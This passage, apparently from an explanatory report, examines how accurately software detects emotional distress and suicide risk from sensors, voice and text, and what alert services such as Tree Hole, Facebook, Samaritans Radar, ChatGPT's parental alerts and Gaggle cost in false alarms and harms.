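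The researchers measured success with *F1*, which combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × (PPV × sensitivity) / (PPV + sensitivity)

The software in the imaginary school has a PPV of 25% and a sensitivity of 75%, so its F1 score is 0.375 for pupils in distress and about 0.97 for the others. Kunc and colleagues average the two scores, which would give the software 0.67, although it classifies 95% of pupils correctly. Averaging makes it harder for a model to score well by usually giving the more common answer.

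For people the model had never seen, the scores were:

| Task in daily life | Best model using the encoder | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Moving or still | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Intense emotion or not | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The researchers made the activity task somewhat easier by removing the ambiguous moments between rest and movement. But the result still shows that the encoder picked up real information about the body, so poor signals alone can't explain the failure on emotion. The emotion task may also have been harder than ordinary monitoring, because an earlier model had chosen many of the moments when the wearer's body seemed to show an intense emotion. Some of the "no" answers therefore probably came from moments with body signals similar to those behind a "yes".

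Next, the researchers tested each person on later days than those used for training. Models trained only on other people's data scored 0.42 to 0.44, worse than guessing, which scored 0.49. Models trained only on the person's own earlier days reached 0.53 to 0.54. Adding everyone else's data to the person's own lowered the score to between 0.44 and 0.47, and the two million unlabelled pieces made no difference to the personal models. The personal models' improvement over guessing was statistically significant, but 0.54 is still far too low to justify sending a helper.

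### The same models across nineteen datasets

*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 kinds of model on 19 public datasets of pulse and skin conductance, always using different people for training and testing. The models had to tell high arousal from low, and pleasant from unpleasant. The best F1 score for a dataset ranged from about 0.3 to 0.99, so results from one dataset can mislead.

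Some of the highest scores came from staged situations, such as digital job interviews that experts had labelled. Results from daily life were mixed. In a 13-week study at a university, a setting close to the case of the student in the library, the best model scored 0.82 for arousal but only 0.41 for valence. In another study, which followed 88 people through five ordinary days, the best model scored 0.94 for valence. An operator can't tell in advance which of these groups its users will resemble. Each of these scores is also the best of many for its dataset, chosen after the test, whereas a builder has to pick one model beforehand.

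Skin conductance alone gave the best result more often than pulse alone or the two together, so a watch without a skin conductance sensor is probably at a disadvantage.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on all but one of the real-life datasets and tested them on the one left out. F1 never exceeded 0.49. Many laboratory datasets take the label from the task, so everyone doing mental arithmetic in front of a stern panel is labelled as stressed, including those who enjoy it. Models trained on such labels reached an F1 of at most 0.63 on datasets in which people had reported their own feelings. A vendor's figure from task-labelled data is therefore weak evidence of how well a system detects felt emotion.

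### Voices and transcripts

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) asked whether software trained on listeners' opinions can estimate what speakers themselves report. They trained one model on the audio of a large podcast collection and others on its transcripts, using listeners' ratings of arousal and valence. They tested the models on 273 spoken monologues, averaging about two minutes, whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards.

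They measured agreement with the *concordance correlation coefficient*, which compares two sets of ratings, x and y:

CCC = 2 × covariance(x, y) / (variance(x) + variance(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated ratings. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when a model's estimates are consistently too high or too low. If four speakers rate their arousal 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the model estimates 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is 0.1/0.14, or about 0.71. This matters for an alarm with a fixed threshold, because a constant overestimate of 0.2 can set it off for many calm people.

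The sound model's estimates of arousal had an agreement score of 0.48 with listeners' ratings but 0.03 with the speakers' own ratings. The transcript models' estimates matched the speakers' ratings little better. Training a better model on listeners' ratings probably wouldn't help, because those ratings didn't agree with the speakers' either (−0.04).

Results for valence were more promising. Most models agreed with the speakers at about 0.3, and they generally did at least as well with transcripts as with sound. A language model also scored each monologue from 1 to 5 for how much its content mattered to the speaker, giving real and personal events higher scores than hypothetical or distant ones. Agreement on valence rose to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the most personal material and was close to zero for the least personal.

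This is encouraging for a system that listens for distress, since someone describing her own despair is talking about something that matters to her. But a language model, not the speakers, judged which monologues mattered. The same model produced the best valence estimates, so whatever led it to classify a monologue as personal may also have made that monologue easy for it to rate. Splitting 273 monologues into five levels leaves about 55 in each on average, too few for much confidence in the exact figures.

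El-Tawil and colleagues found a much smaller drop on a second collection of recordings, in which actors performed conversations. The sound model's agreement on arousal was 0.61 with observers and 0.53 with the actors. The actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were observers too. As with posed faces, a test on acted speech will tend to overstate how well the product works.

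### Calibrate to the person, or ask her

Resting pulse differs from person to person, so a system that uses body signals should compare each person's readings with her own baseline. Tutunji et al. (2023) concluded that software detects momentary stress best when it uses the individual's own data. The personal models in Wrocław were trained and tuned on the first half of each person's days, with the wearer's own answers as labels. A new user would have to spend weeks providing similar data before the system could interpret her signals. If she were miserable throughout those weeks, the system would treat misery as her normal state.

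Calibration also becomes less accurate over time. Sakimura and colleagues had enough data to follow six workers from the first period to the second. A personal model's accuracy fell from 77% to 72% when they tested it on the later months. Even 77% overstates the model's ability, because most of the recorded moments were calm and a model could often be right by predicting "calm". Given one aroused moment and one calm moment from the same period, it ranked them correctly only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

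People with mental illness need calibration most, because their physical signals and self-reports may not follow the patterns of healthy volunteers. Kunc and colleagues excluded them from the study and warn that a system trained on healthy people shouldn't be used by people with mental illness. The researchers also excluded anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more, because the signal from the optical sensor was too poor, and note that such sensors can work less well on darker skin.

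If calibration requires weeks of questions anyway, it is often simpler to use the sensor only to time the questions and to use the person's answers to decide whether to involve a helper. The Wrocław project tried the timing part. Its watch prompted a question when the earlier model detected a possible intense emotion, and this collected over 37% more reports of emotion than asking at random times. With this approach, a wrong guess only makes the student's watch buzz, whereas an alarm based on the sensor alone would have led her friend to make a worried phone call.

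Asking people how they feel can also miss those in danger, because they may hide it or not answer. Silence is an unreliable sign of danger, though. The typical student in the Dutch study left a third of the questions unanswered, or more than one of the four asked each day, and the researchers had screened these students for good mental health.

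## Services that send people after reading written messages

People can state in a written message that they intend to kill themselves, and sometimes how and when, which a face or pulse cannot show. Software can look for such statements without estimating the writer's feelings, but it still has to distinguish a plan from a joke or a song lyric. Four services have worked this way. Volunteers in China run Tree Hole, Facebook runs a detection system, and OpenAI sends alerts from ChatGPT to parents and to contacts that adults have chosen. The British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans ran the fourth, Samaritans Radar, for nine days.

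| | Tree Hole | Facebook | Samaritans Radar | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software reads | Public comments on Weibo | Posts and friends' comments | Public tweets | Conversations with the chatbot |
| Who reviews an alert | Volunteers | Company staff | Nobody | Trained reviewers |
| Who gets the request | A volunteer, then sometimes family or police | Emergency services, in serious cases | A subscriber who follows the writer | A linked parent or a chosen adult |
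| What the helper learns | The message, its risk level and some personal details | Not published | The tweet, with advice | The type of concern, without a transcript |
| Did the writer agree? | No | Not asked | No | Yes |

### Tree Hole: from a comment to a volunteer

In 2012 a young woman known on the Chinese social network Weibo as Zou Fan killed herself. Her account became what Chinese users call a *tree hole*, a place to confide feelings. *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology* (Yang, Xia et al., 2021) reports that 350,000 people left more than two million comments there, mostly at night and mostly about suicide. A program by Huang Zhisheng, an AI researcher in Amsterdam, reads new comments around the clock and gives each a risk level from 0 to 10.

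| Risk level | What the comment expresses | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | No wish to die, however much pain | No alert |
| 4 and 5 | A wish to die, without a known method or plan | No alert |
| 6 and 7 | A plan or a chosen method, without a date | A volunteer writes privately |
| 8 to 10 | A plan with a rough date, an attempt expected soon, or one that may be under way | Volunteers also try to reach family or friends |

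The levels come from hand-written rules. A *knowledge graph*, a structured store of concepts and the links between them, covers ways of talking about suicide plans and about time. Fu, Song and colleagues give the rule for level 8 in *Distant Supervision for Mental Health Management in Social Media*. The comment must mention a suicide plan and a future time, in any order, without negating them.

None of this requires inferring emotions. A comment about unbearable pain is rated level 3 at most if the writer expresses no wish to die, and the volunteers aren't told about it. Fu and colleagues explain that sadness and anger don't necessarily imply high risk, which is why the rules are based on whether the writer mentions a method and a plan. This makes an alert easy to justify to the volunteer who receives it, but it misses people who don't disclose their plans.

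Volunteers receive alerts in a daily report to their group on WeChat, a messaging app. The report gives the comment, its risk level, a link to the account, and the writer's gender, age and city. Volunteers choose whom to approach, write to them through Weibo and judge the risk again from the conversation. At level 8 or above, they search online for the person's family and friends and warn them of the danger. If someone doesn't answer and their posts still point to high risk, the volunteers ask the police to step in, which Yang and colleagues concede is controversial. The program rated few comments at level 8 or above. Of the 5,766 it flagged between November 2018 and May 2020, 94% were at level 6 or 7.

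Feng's *This AI bot finds suicidal messages on China's Weibo* describes one man who was glad to be contacted. Wang Le, in his late twenties, had a social phobia so severe that relatives left food at his front gate. He wrote about his despair on Weibo, and a stranger soon messaged him to ask if he was OK. She was a psychological consultant who had found him through the program, and they became friends. People who resented being contacted, or whose families learned of their suicide plans from a stranger, might view the experience less favorably.

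The project had 389 volunteers when Yang and colleagues wrote, including more than 60 experts in psychiatry or psychology and 70 trained counsellors. Newcomers first study the project's rescue guideline and take a test with a pass mark of 60 out of 100, which 93% pass. They then attend 20 sessions of 60 to 90 minutes on subjects such as depression, crisis intervention and ethics. The pass mark for a second test is 100, but they can retake it until they pass. This is far more preparation than a friend or parent gets. However, the tests mostly measure knowledge, and Yang and colleagues admit that it is hard to supervise what volunteers do online.

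### What Tree Hole counts as a prevented suicide

Yang and colleagues report that the project prevented 3,629 potential suicides between July 2018 and December 2020. The number comes from forms on which volunteers grade their own rescues from 1 to 5, a scale separate from the program's risk levels.

| Grade | What the volunteer reports | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sent a message and got no reply | 5,283 |
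| 2 | Got a reply, or joined a rescue group | 2,804 |
| 3 | Exchanged several messages, and the suicidal mood eased | 1,969 |
| 4 | Made personal contact, or alerted family, an employer or the police | 801 |
| 5 | Won the person's trust and got them to express their feelings, or helped stop a group suicide | 859 |
| Total | | 11,716 |

The figure of 3,629 includes everyone at grades 3 to 5. More than half are at grade 3, where the evidence is a volunteer's impression that someone's mood had improved over a few messages. Moods also improve without help, and the project had no comparison group of similar people who weren't contacted. Most people who write about suicide don't go on to die by it, so the true number of deaths prevented is probably much smaller than 3,629, though it can't be calculated from the forms.

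Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the people they contacted later killed themselves.

The volunteers' forms record 7,844 people from January 2019 to March 2020, but the program flagged only 3,236 users at level 6 or above over a slightly longer period, from November 2018 to May 2020. Either the volunteers approached many people whom the program hadn't flagged, or the forms count some people more than once, which could easily happen because every member of a rescue team fills in a form. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the number of rescues that began with the software is unknown.

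Of the 11,716 people, 45% never answered the volunteers. In the last three months of 2019, when the volunteers were busiest, they recorded 3,384 people, and 57% didn't answer. A service that has strangers write to people in distress should expect about half of those people not to reply, and should decide beforehand what the volunteer does next.

### How accurately software reads text

Yang and colleagues checked the program using 16 days of its reports. It had flagged 163 of 21,356 comments, and they judged 82% of those alerts correct (the positive predictive value), which means about 134 were correct and 29 were mistaken. They do not report sensitivity, which would have required reading a sample of the 21,193 comments the program did not flag, but they say the program still misses some high-risk comments.

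Fu and colleagues built a second classifier, whose alarms also go to Tree Hole's volunteers, and measured both its false alarms and its misses. They trained a language model in three stages, first on labels from the hand-written rules, then on labels corrected by psychology students, and finally on a small set labelled by psychologists. The last stage added ten facts about each writer's account, such as how active it was at night and how often the writer used words like "I". On the psychologists' set, precision (positive predictive value) was 80.75% and recall (sensitivity) was 75.41%. About four in five alarms were therefore correct, and the classifier missed about a quarter of the high-risk comments.

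A builder can't assume that the classifier's 81% precision will hold in live use. Several thousand comments arrive each day, and typically fewer than ten show high risk, but the students' set contained similar numbers of high-risk and low-risk comments. If the psychologists' set was balanced in the same way, the classifier wrongly flagged about 18% of the low-risk comments. On a day with 3,000 comments, ten of them high-risk, it would raise about 540 false alarms and correctly flag seven or eight comments. The true number of false alarms should be lower, since most everyday comments are probably easier to dismiss than those in a test set.

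Both studies also use expert readers' judgments as the standard. An alert is correct if the comment fits the description of level 6 or above, and neither study tracked what the writers went on to do. This standard is still more useful than a label on a photograph of a frown, because the description concerns what someone has written about their plans, and a volunteer can read the comment before acting.

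### Facebook: from a post to the police

Facebook users have long been able to report a friend's worrying post. In 2017 the company added software to find posts that nobody had reported. Its engineers began with keywords, but these also matched exaggerations, such as people saying they had so much homework that they wanted to kill themselves. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), the engineers had few examples of real suicidal posts and a vast number of ordinary ones, so early versions raised too many false alarms for reviewers to handle. It helped to use a much smaller set of counter-examples, made up of posts that friends had reported but trained reviewers had judged harmless. Many of these contained exaggerations about homework.

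The software also reads the comments under a post. Facebook (2018) found that friends often asked where the writer was when the danger was immediate, and offered to talk when the post was less urgent. The software also considers the time and day of the week, and sends posts that score high enough to a reviewer. Comments are useful because friends know things about the writer that software doesn't, but this method probably works less well for people whose posts nobody answers, who may need help most.

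The training examples came from reviewers' decisions, so the software learned to predict what a reviewer would decide. In its accounts, Facebook doesn't describe correcting the software based on what the police found when they arrived. If reviewers tend to misread a certain kind of post, the software will learn the same mistake.

When a reviewer thinks the writer may be at risk, Facebook shows the writer helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. In serious cases it calls the emergency services, usually a local 911 centre in the United States, and uses AI to help locate the person. Officers or other responders then make a *wellness check*, a visit to see whether someone is safe. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* quotes Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, as saying in late 2018 that the system had led to 3,500 reports to responders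 in a year, or about ten a day. That figure excluded Europe, where Facebook hadn't introduced the system, and cases that began with another user's report. Two months earlier, Card had put the number of wellness checks at "over 1,000". The two figures may have measured different things, or Card's may have been old.

Neither number measures how often the person was in danger. Facebook wouldn't release the system's accuracy, and Davis argued that too much detail could let people game it. That is a reason to keep the scoring method secret, but the company could publish the share of visits that found a real emergency without revealing that method. Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar, told MPR News that such a system needs open scrutiny because it can bring police to someone's home, which carries its own risks. He also feared that people who expect a police visit will stop talking honestly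 about suicide.

Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes much the same arrangement today on Facebook and Instagram. Software finds possible cases in many countries and helps prioritize them for staff, who decide whether to recommend calling emergency responders. Meta says these actions have saved lives but gives no figures. Instagram also notifies parents who use its supervision feature if their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. Because the searches themselves trigger this alert, the parent can at least be sure that they took place.

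### Samaritans Radar: alerts to followers

Samaritans launched Radar as an "online safety net" on 29 October 2014 (Samaritans, 2014). Anyone on Twitter could sign up, and software scanned the public tweets of everyone they followed. It looked for phrases such as "I hate myself", according to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*. No reviewer checked the matches. *Trying out Samaritans Radar*, by a subscriber called celesteh, reproduces the resulting email, which announced a tweet from someone "who may be going through a tough time". A link led to the tweet and a question about whether it worried the subscriber. Subscribers who answered yes were advised to consider whether the tweet was out of character and to ask the writer gently how they were doing.

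The people whose tweets Radar monitored did not know about it. Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014) reports that by 2 November, 3,000 people had signed up and Radar was tracking more than 1.64 million accounts, or about 550 per subscriber on average. Samaritans at first let only organisations ask to have their tweets excluded, but later extended this to individuals who found out about the monitoring.

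Samaritans argued that the tweets were public and that subscribers could have seen them anyway. But an email from a suicide-prevention charity could draw attention to a tweet that few people would otherwise notice, such as one sent at three in the morning to a handful of followers. Critics pointed out that the subscriber might be a bully or a stalker, who would learn when the writer was most vulnerable. People with mental illness also used Twitter to support each other, and some said they would have to censor themselves. Responsible Data's account suggests that the designers treated any bleak tweet as a cry for help, when many people were just saying how they felt.

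Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later, and closed it for good in March 2015, deleting the data. In a letter that Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) prints in full, the UK data protection regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law. The regulator knew of no complaint showing that anyone had suffered harm in the few days Radar operated.

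The regulator also mentions media reports that only 4% of Radar's alerts were genuine. This figure is second-hand and not directly comparable with Tree Hole's 82%, because different people judged the alerts by different standards. Still, a large gap would not be surprising, since Tree Hole's program scans a page where people go to write about suicide and its rules require a plan or a method, while Radar applied a list of phrases to whatever people tweeted. Samaritans had tested Radar on many people, but most had some connection with the project and many were keen for it to succeed.

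### ChatGPT: alerts to parents and chosen contacts

OpenAI started with teenagers, announcing in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would alert parents who had linked their account to their child's with the child's consent. If software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case and contacts the parent if it sees signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false but argued that this was better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact the police if it couldn't reach a parent.

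According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, reviewers now also look for signs of disordered eating, and OpenAI may notify a parent if it closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The notice gives the type of concern and some advice, but none of the conversation. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does it.

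Trusted Contact, the feature in the student's story, followed in May 2026. The contact has a week to accept and can withdraw later. OpenAI promises that no human will review a conversation unless the user has first received the warning that the student saw, though she may also learn from it which words to avoid next time. The feature works only on personal accounts, so it would not cover the student when she uses her university account.

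OpenAI gives contacts more detailed guidance than Radar's subscribers got. It advises them to ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, and notes research showing that the question doesn't increase suicidal thoughts. If they can't reach the person, it suggests trying someone else who might be able to check on them. But the guidance is on a web page that a frightened friend may be reading for the first time, while Tree Hole's volunteers have had 20 training sessions.

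The best outside evidence on whether the alerts arrive comes from tests of the teenage version. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts in 2026, and no parent account received an alert. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and said she had cut herself and wanted to go deeper. No alert had arrived after 15 minutes. On another account, a tester wrote about making a plan to end it, and no alert had arrived after half an hour. Some conversations went on for an hour.

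Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total, presumably both from accounts outside the newly linked group. Because one conversation contains many prompts and needs only one alert, these figures don't imply a sensitivity of 0.4%. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts. Its help page warns that alerts may not work until a few hours after linking, which could explain some of the missing alerts if the testers started straight away. The same delay could affect a parent who links the accounts because of something frightening that happened that evening.

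Trusted Contact has had no comparable test, and its reach is unclear. OpenAI told NPR in September 2026 that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Yet the chatbot had never mentioned the feature to NPR's reporter, her editor or several other users, and it didn't mention it to a colleague who opened a new account. When the reporter asked about it, ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested she was thinking of another app.

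### Consent against coverage

Radar had consent from the followers who acted as helpers, but not from the people whose messages it monitored. Tree Hole does the same with trained volunteers instead of followers, while Facebook asks neither the writer nor the police. Only OpenAI asks both the helper and the person being monitored, although a teenager whose parents insist on linking accounts may not feel free to refuse.

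Services cover fewer people when they ask for consent first. Radar watched 1.64 million accounts after three thousand people signed up, whereas Trusted Contact covers only the people who sign up themselves. They must also do so before they need it. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in peer support groups for suicidal thoughts had told her they wanted to name someone while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would respond to a chatbot's prompt, because those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden.

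OpenAI could reduce this drawback by offering the feature to everyone when they open an account, as Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, recommended to NPR. Users would still decide whether to turn it on, and they would do so before a crisis. Tree Hole faces a harder choice because the people whose messages it reads have never dealt with the project. Its volunteers can at least start with a private message that the person is free to ignore, and call family only when the person's stated plan includes a date.

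Tree Hole has published the most about whether its service helps. Its figures show that many people answer a stranger's message, but not whether fewer people died. Facebook has counted its calls to responders without saying what the responders found, and Radar closed before anyone could measure its effect. OpenAI has not reported in its announcements or help pages how many alerts it has sent or what happened afterwards. It knows who received each notice, so it could learn a good deal with little effort by asking them a week later whether they reached the person, whether the alarm was real and whether the call helped. A trial would still be needed to compare these cases with similar ones in which no one got a notice.

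## False alarms: how many to expect and what they cost

At any moment very few people are in acute danger, so a system that monitors everyone can raise mostly false alarms even when its software is accurate. How much this matters depends on the response to each alarm. An unnecessary phone call does little harm, but sending the police can lead to someone spending the night in a cell or suffering something worse.

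### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a service watches 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,500 are in acute danger. The software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which would be very good for software of this kind. It flags 1,350 of the people in danger and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which adds 9,985 false alarms. About 12% of the 11,335 alarms are real.

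With b for the base rate, here 0.0015, the general formula is:

PPV = (b × sensitivity) / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

When b is this small, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of real alarms only from 12% to 13%. If specificity fell to 90%, there would be 99,850 false alarms, and only about 1% of alarms would be real.

A second check, such as a human reviewer, might pass 90% of the real alarms and reject 95% of the false ones. That would leave 1,215 real alarms and about 499 false ones, so 71% would be real. But the reviewer would also wrongly dismiss 135 people in danger. Including the 150 that the software missed, 285 people would get no help.

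| Design | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 90% specificity | 1,350 | 99,850 | 1.3% | 150 |
| Software, 99% specificity | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| The same, plus a reviewer who rejects 95% of false alarms | 1,215 | 499 | 71% | 285 |
| The same, plus a reviewer who rejects 50% of false alarms | 1,215 | 4,993 | 20% | 285 |

### When the reviewer sees what the machine saw

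The table includes the last row because 95% is probably too optimistic. A reviewer might easily reject 95% of ordinary harmless messages, but those rarely reach the reviewer. The harmless messages that do are ones the software has wrongly flagged, often because they really are ambiguous. A reviewer who sees only a flagged sentence about wanting to die, and not the novel it comes from, will find it alarming too. If the reviewer always agrees with the software, the share of real alarms stays at 12%.

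A second check helps most when it adds new evidence, such as the rest of the conversation or the person's own explanation of what she meant. Reviewers also need enough time. *Beyond the Classroom*, a law journal's post on school monitoring, notes critics' doubts about low-paid reviewers who have to process hundreds of incidents an hour. A reviewer who handles 200 an hour has 18 seconds for each.

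A false alarm from software that detects guns rather than emotions shows the problem. Omnilert sells software that searches school camera footage for firearms, and its staff review possible matches before the school sees them, as Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* In October 2025 the software flagged a bag of Doritos outside a school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Four students are now suing. They allege that the software reported 90% confidence, and that the reviewers looked at the same image, missed the mistake and forwarded it, according to *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The students' lawyers say in *Omnilert Litigation* (Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law) that officials then cancelled the alert, but armed police still came, handcuffed the teenagers and searched them. No court has yet tested these claims. A confidence score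 of 90% doesn't mean that nine in ten such alerts are real. If guns are much rarer than harmless objects that resemble them, most of the alerts could be false.

### Scanning again and again

The 99% specificity in the example applies to a single check of each person. If the service checks everyone once a week for 40 weeks, it would raise about 399,000 false alarms on average. If the errors are independent from week to week, someone who is never in danger has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance down to 1% would require a specificity of about 99.975% on every check.

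In practice, the software tends to repeat its errors with the same people. A student who writes horror stories may set it off every month, so false alarms will affect fewer people, but affect them more often, than if errors were random. Repeated checks also give the software more chances to catch someone it missed, at least if she keeps writing about how she feels.

Gaggle, an American company whose software scans what pupils write on school accounts, works on a much larger scale. In its *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025), Gaggle says it has analysed over 38.5 billion pieces of student content since 2019 and notified schools of more than 2.48 million incidents, or one for roughly every 15,500 pieces. If notifications fell at random at that rate, a student who produced 1,600 pieces in a year would have about a 10% chance of at least one. In Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of students, or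 nearly 2,200, did have at least one in a year, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). At the district's arts school it was about one in four, perhaps because students there write more fiction.

### What Gaggle found in Lawrence, Kansas

Gaggle's software sends anything suspicious to the company's human reviewers, who alert the school if they think it might be serious. If they see imminent danger, they phone school officials, and in rare cases where nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

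The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, started using Gaggle in November 2023 and received more than 1,200 alerts over the next ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (The Washington Post, 2025) gives the example of a girl who wrote "I wanted to kill" about a fly in an email to her grandmother. It also reports that when a student asked for the records of what Gaggle had flagged, Gaggle blocked the school's reply.

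So about a third of the alerts concerned something real, much higher than the 12% in the worked example. But the two figures measure different things, because Lawrence's alerts covered not only suicide but also swearing, drink and fights, which are far more common than acute danger. Some of the alerts that officials didn't dismiss ended with a teacher telling a student off for their choice of words. In the first few weeks, only nine of 188 alerts were in the most urgent category, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. So probably well under a third of the alerts involved a student in serious danger.

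Nobody knows how many students in danger the software missed. In Budington's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, the district said it had no audits of whether Gaggle works or is biased.

Lawrence has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. Nine current and former students are suing the district over the monitoring. The jury trial is scheduled for January 2027 (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

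### The case for monitoring

Gaggle's defenders argue that the alternative is worse. The old keyword filter in Lawrence made 546,572 detections in the time Gaggle made 408, and the superintendent believed that some of Gaggle's alerts had saved lives. A counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that families often have no idea their child is struggling until an alert arrives. Another counsellor there saw some value even in false alarms, because they gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know. In a district near Seattle, a middle-school pupil who may have been a trafficking victim used Gaggle to reach staff, knowing that they read the alerts.

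These accounts are credible, and a school that has found one suicidal child this way will not easily give up the software. The statistics in its favour are weaker. In *Guardian Angel or Big Brother?*, Gaggle presents a 2022 survey of school staff that it commissioned. The customers surveyed put false alarms at a median of 15% and missed cases at zero. The false-alarm figure is far below what Lawrence recorded, and the figure for missed cases can't include those that neither staff nor the software noticed.

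The survey's users also credited such software with preventing a median of one suicide per 200 students over two years. At that rate, Gaggle would prevent 30,000 suicides in two years among the 6 million students it now covers. Gaggle estimates in *Navigating an Ongoing Mental Health Crisis in Students* that it saved 5,790 lives in five years. It covered fewer students in some of those years, but that probably can't explain why the yearly rate based on the survey is more than ten times higher. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the monitoring measurably lowers suicide rates. They quote Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a study of such software for the research organisation RAND, as saying that more alerts won't prevent suicides in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, roughly the cost of employing one more counsellor.

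### An arrest in Tennessee

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends on her school account. They teased her for looking Mexican, and when one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Police arrested her that morning. Her family says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at another school and a psychological evaluation.

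The software was almost certainly Gaggle. Lurye reports that the school's surveillance software picked up the message and that the school uses Gaggle. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, responded that the school system hadn't used Gaggle as intended. Two earlier accounts of the family's lawsuit, Simonson and Riess's *Parents sue Tennessee governor and school district* and Wadhwani's *‘You can blame Gov. Bill Lee’* (2024), don't name any software.

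Patterson wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little room for a teacher to ask what the girl meant. A builder can't assume that an alert will stay with its intended recipient, since the law or a school's own policy may require that person to report it to the police.

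### Forced assessment and police violence

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. The officers who gave these figures to the school board didn't say how many of the children had been in great danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember a forced examination as traumatic, which could make them less willing to ask for help later.

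Police visits can also be fatal. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, which discusses Facebook's wellness checks, quotes Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen, who say that American police killed 1,362 people with mental health issues between 2015 and August 2020, 23% of all the people they killed. The number very probably comes from a database of fatal shootings kept by The Washington Post (2020), which reported 1,324 such deaths over six years, about a quarter of the total. A Post reporter told WFDD that the newspaper counted people as mentally ill only if their family or the police said they were, so the true number may be higher.

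That figure is a poor measure of the danger of wellness checks, because the database covers every kind of encounter, including those in which the person was threatening someone else. The Washington Post's *When calls for help result in police shootings* gives a narrower, more useful count. From 2019 to 2021, police shot and killed at least 178 people they had been called to help, or about 60 a year, in cases where the caller was mainly worried about the person and reported no imminent harm to others. Calculating the risk per visit would also require the number of visits. Outsiders can't tell how many people Facebook has exposed to this risk through false alarms, because the company hasn't disclosed its system's accuracy.

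Deaths are a small part of the harm. In Portland, Oregon, police killed five people in mental health crises between 2017 and 2022 and used lesser force, such as takedowns and pepper spray, on more than 700, according to MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* (2025). In Chicago, one person died in such encounters over four years, and police used other force on more than 150.

### People who stop writing

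Students in Lawrence ask each other, "Will this get Gaggled?" One was flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". In Oklahoma, student Zoe Reiland stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. LHS Budget (2024) reports that Barbara Tholen, who advises Lawrence High School's student newspaper, told the school board that students now saw administrators as "spies" instead of trusted adults.

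Some of this fear is well founded. Gaggle's flags may have outed at least six students in Vancouver to school officials. Durham, North Carolina, dropped the software in 2023 after hearing, among other things, that a self-harm alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family.

No one has measured how many students go quiet, and several of those quoted are suing their school. But even a modest effect would make the system work less well. Suppose 30% of the 1,500 people in danger in the worked example stop writing about it where the software can read it. Real alarms fall from 1,350 to 945, while false alarms stay at 9,985 because people who joke about dying still do so. The share of alarms that are real drops from 12% to under 9%, and the service misses 555 people instead of 150. Without the monitoring, some of those who stopped writing might have confided in a friend by email.

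### Tired helpers

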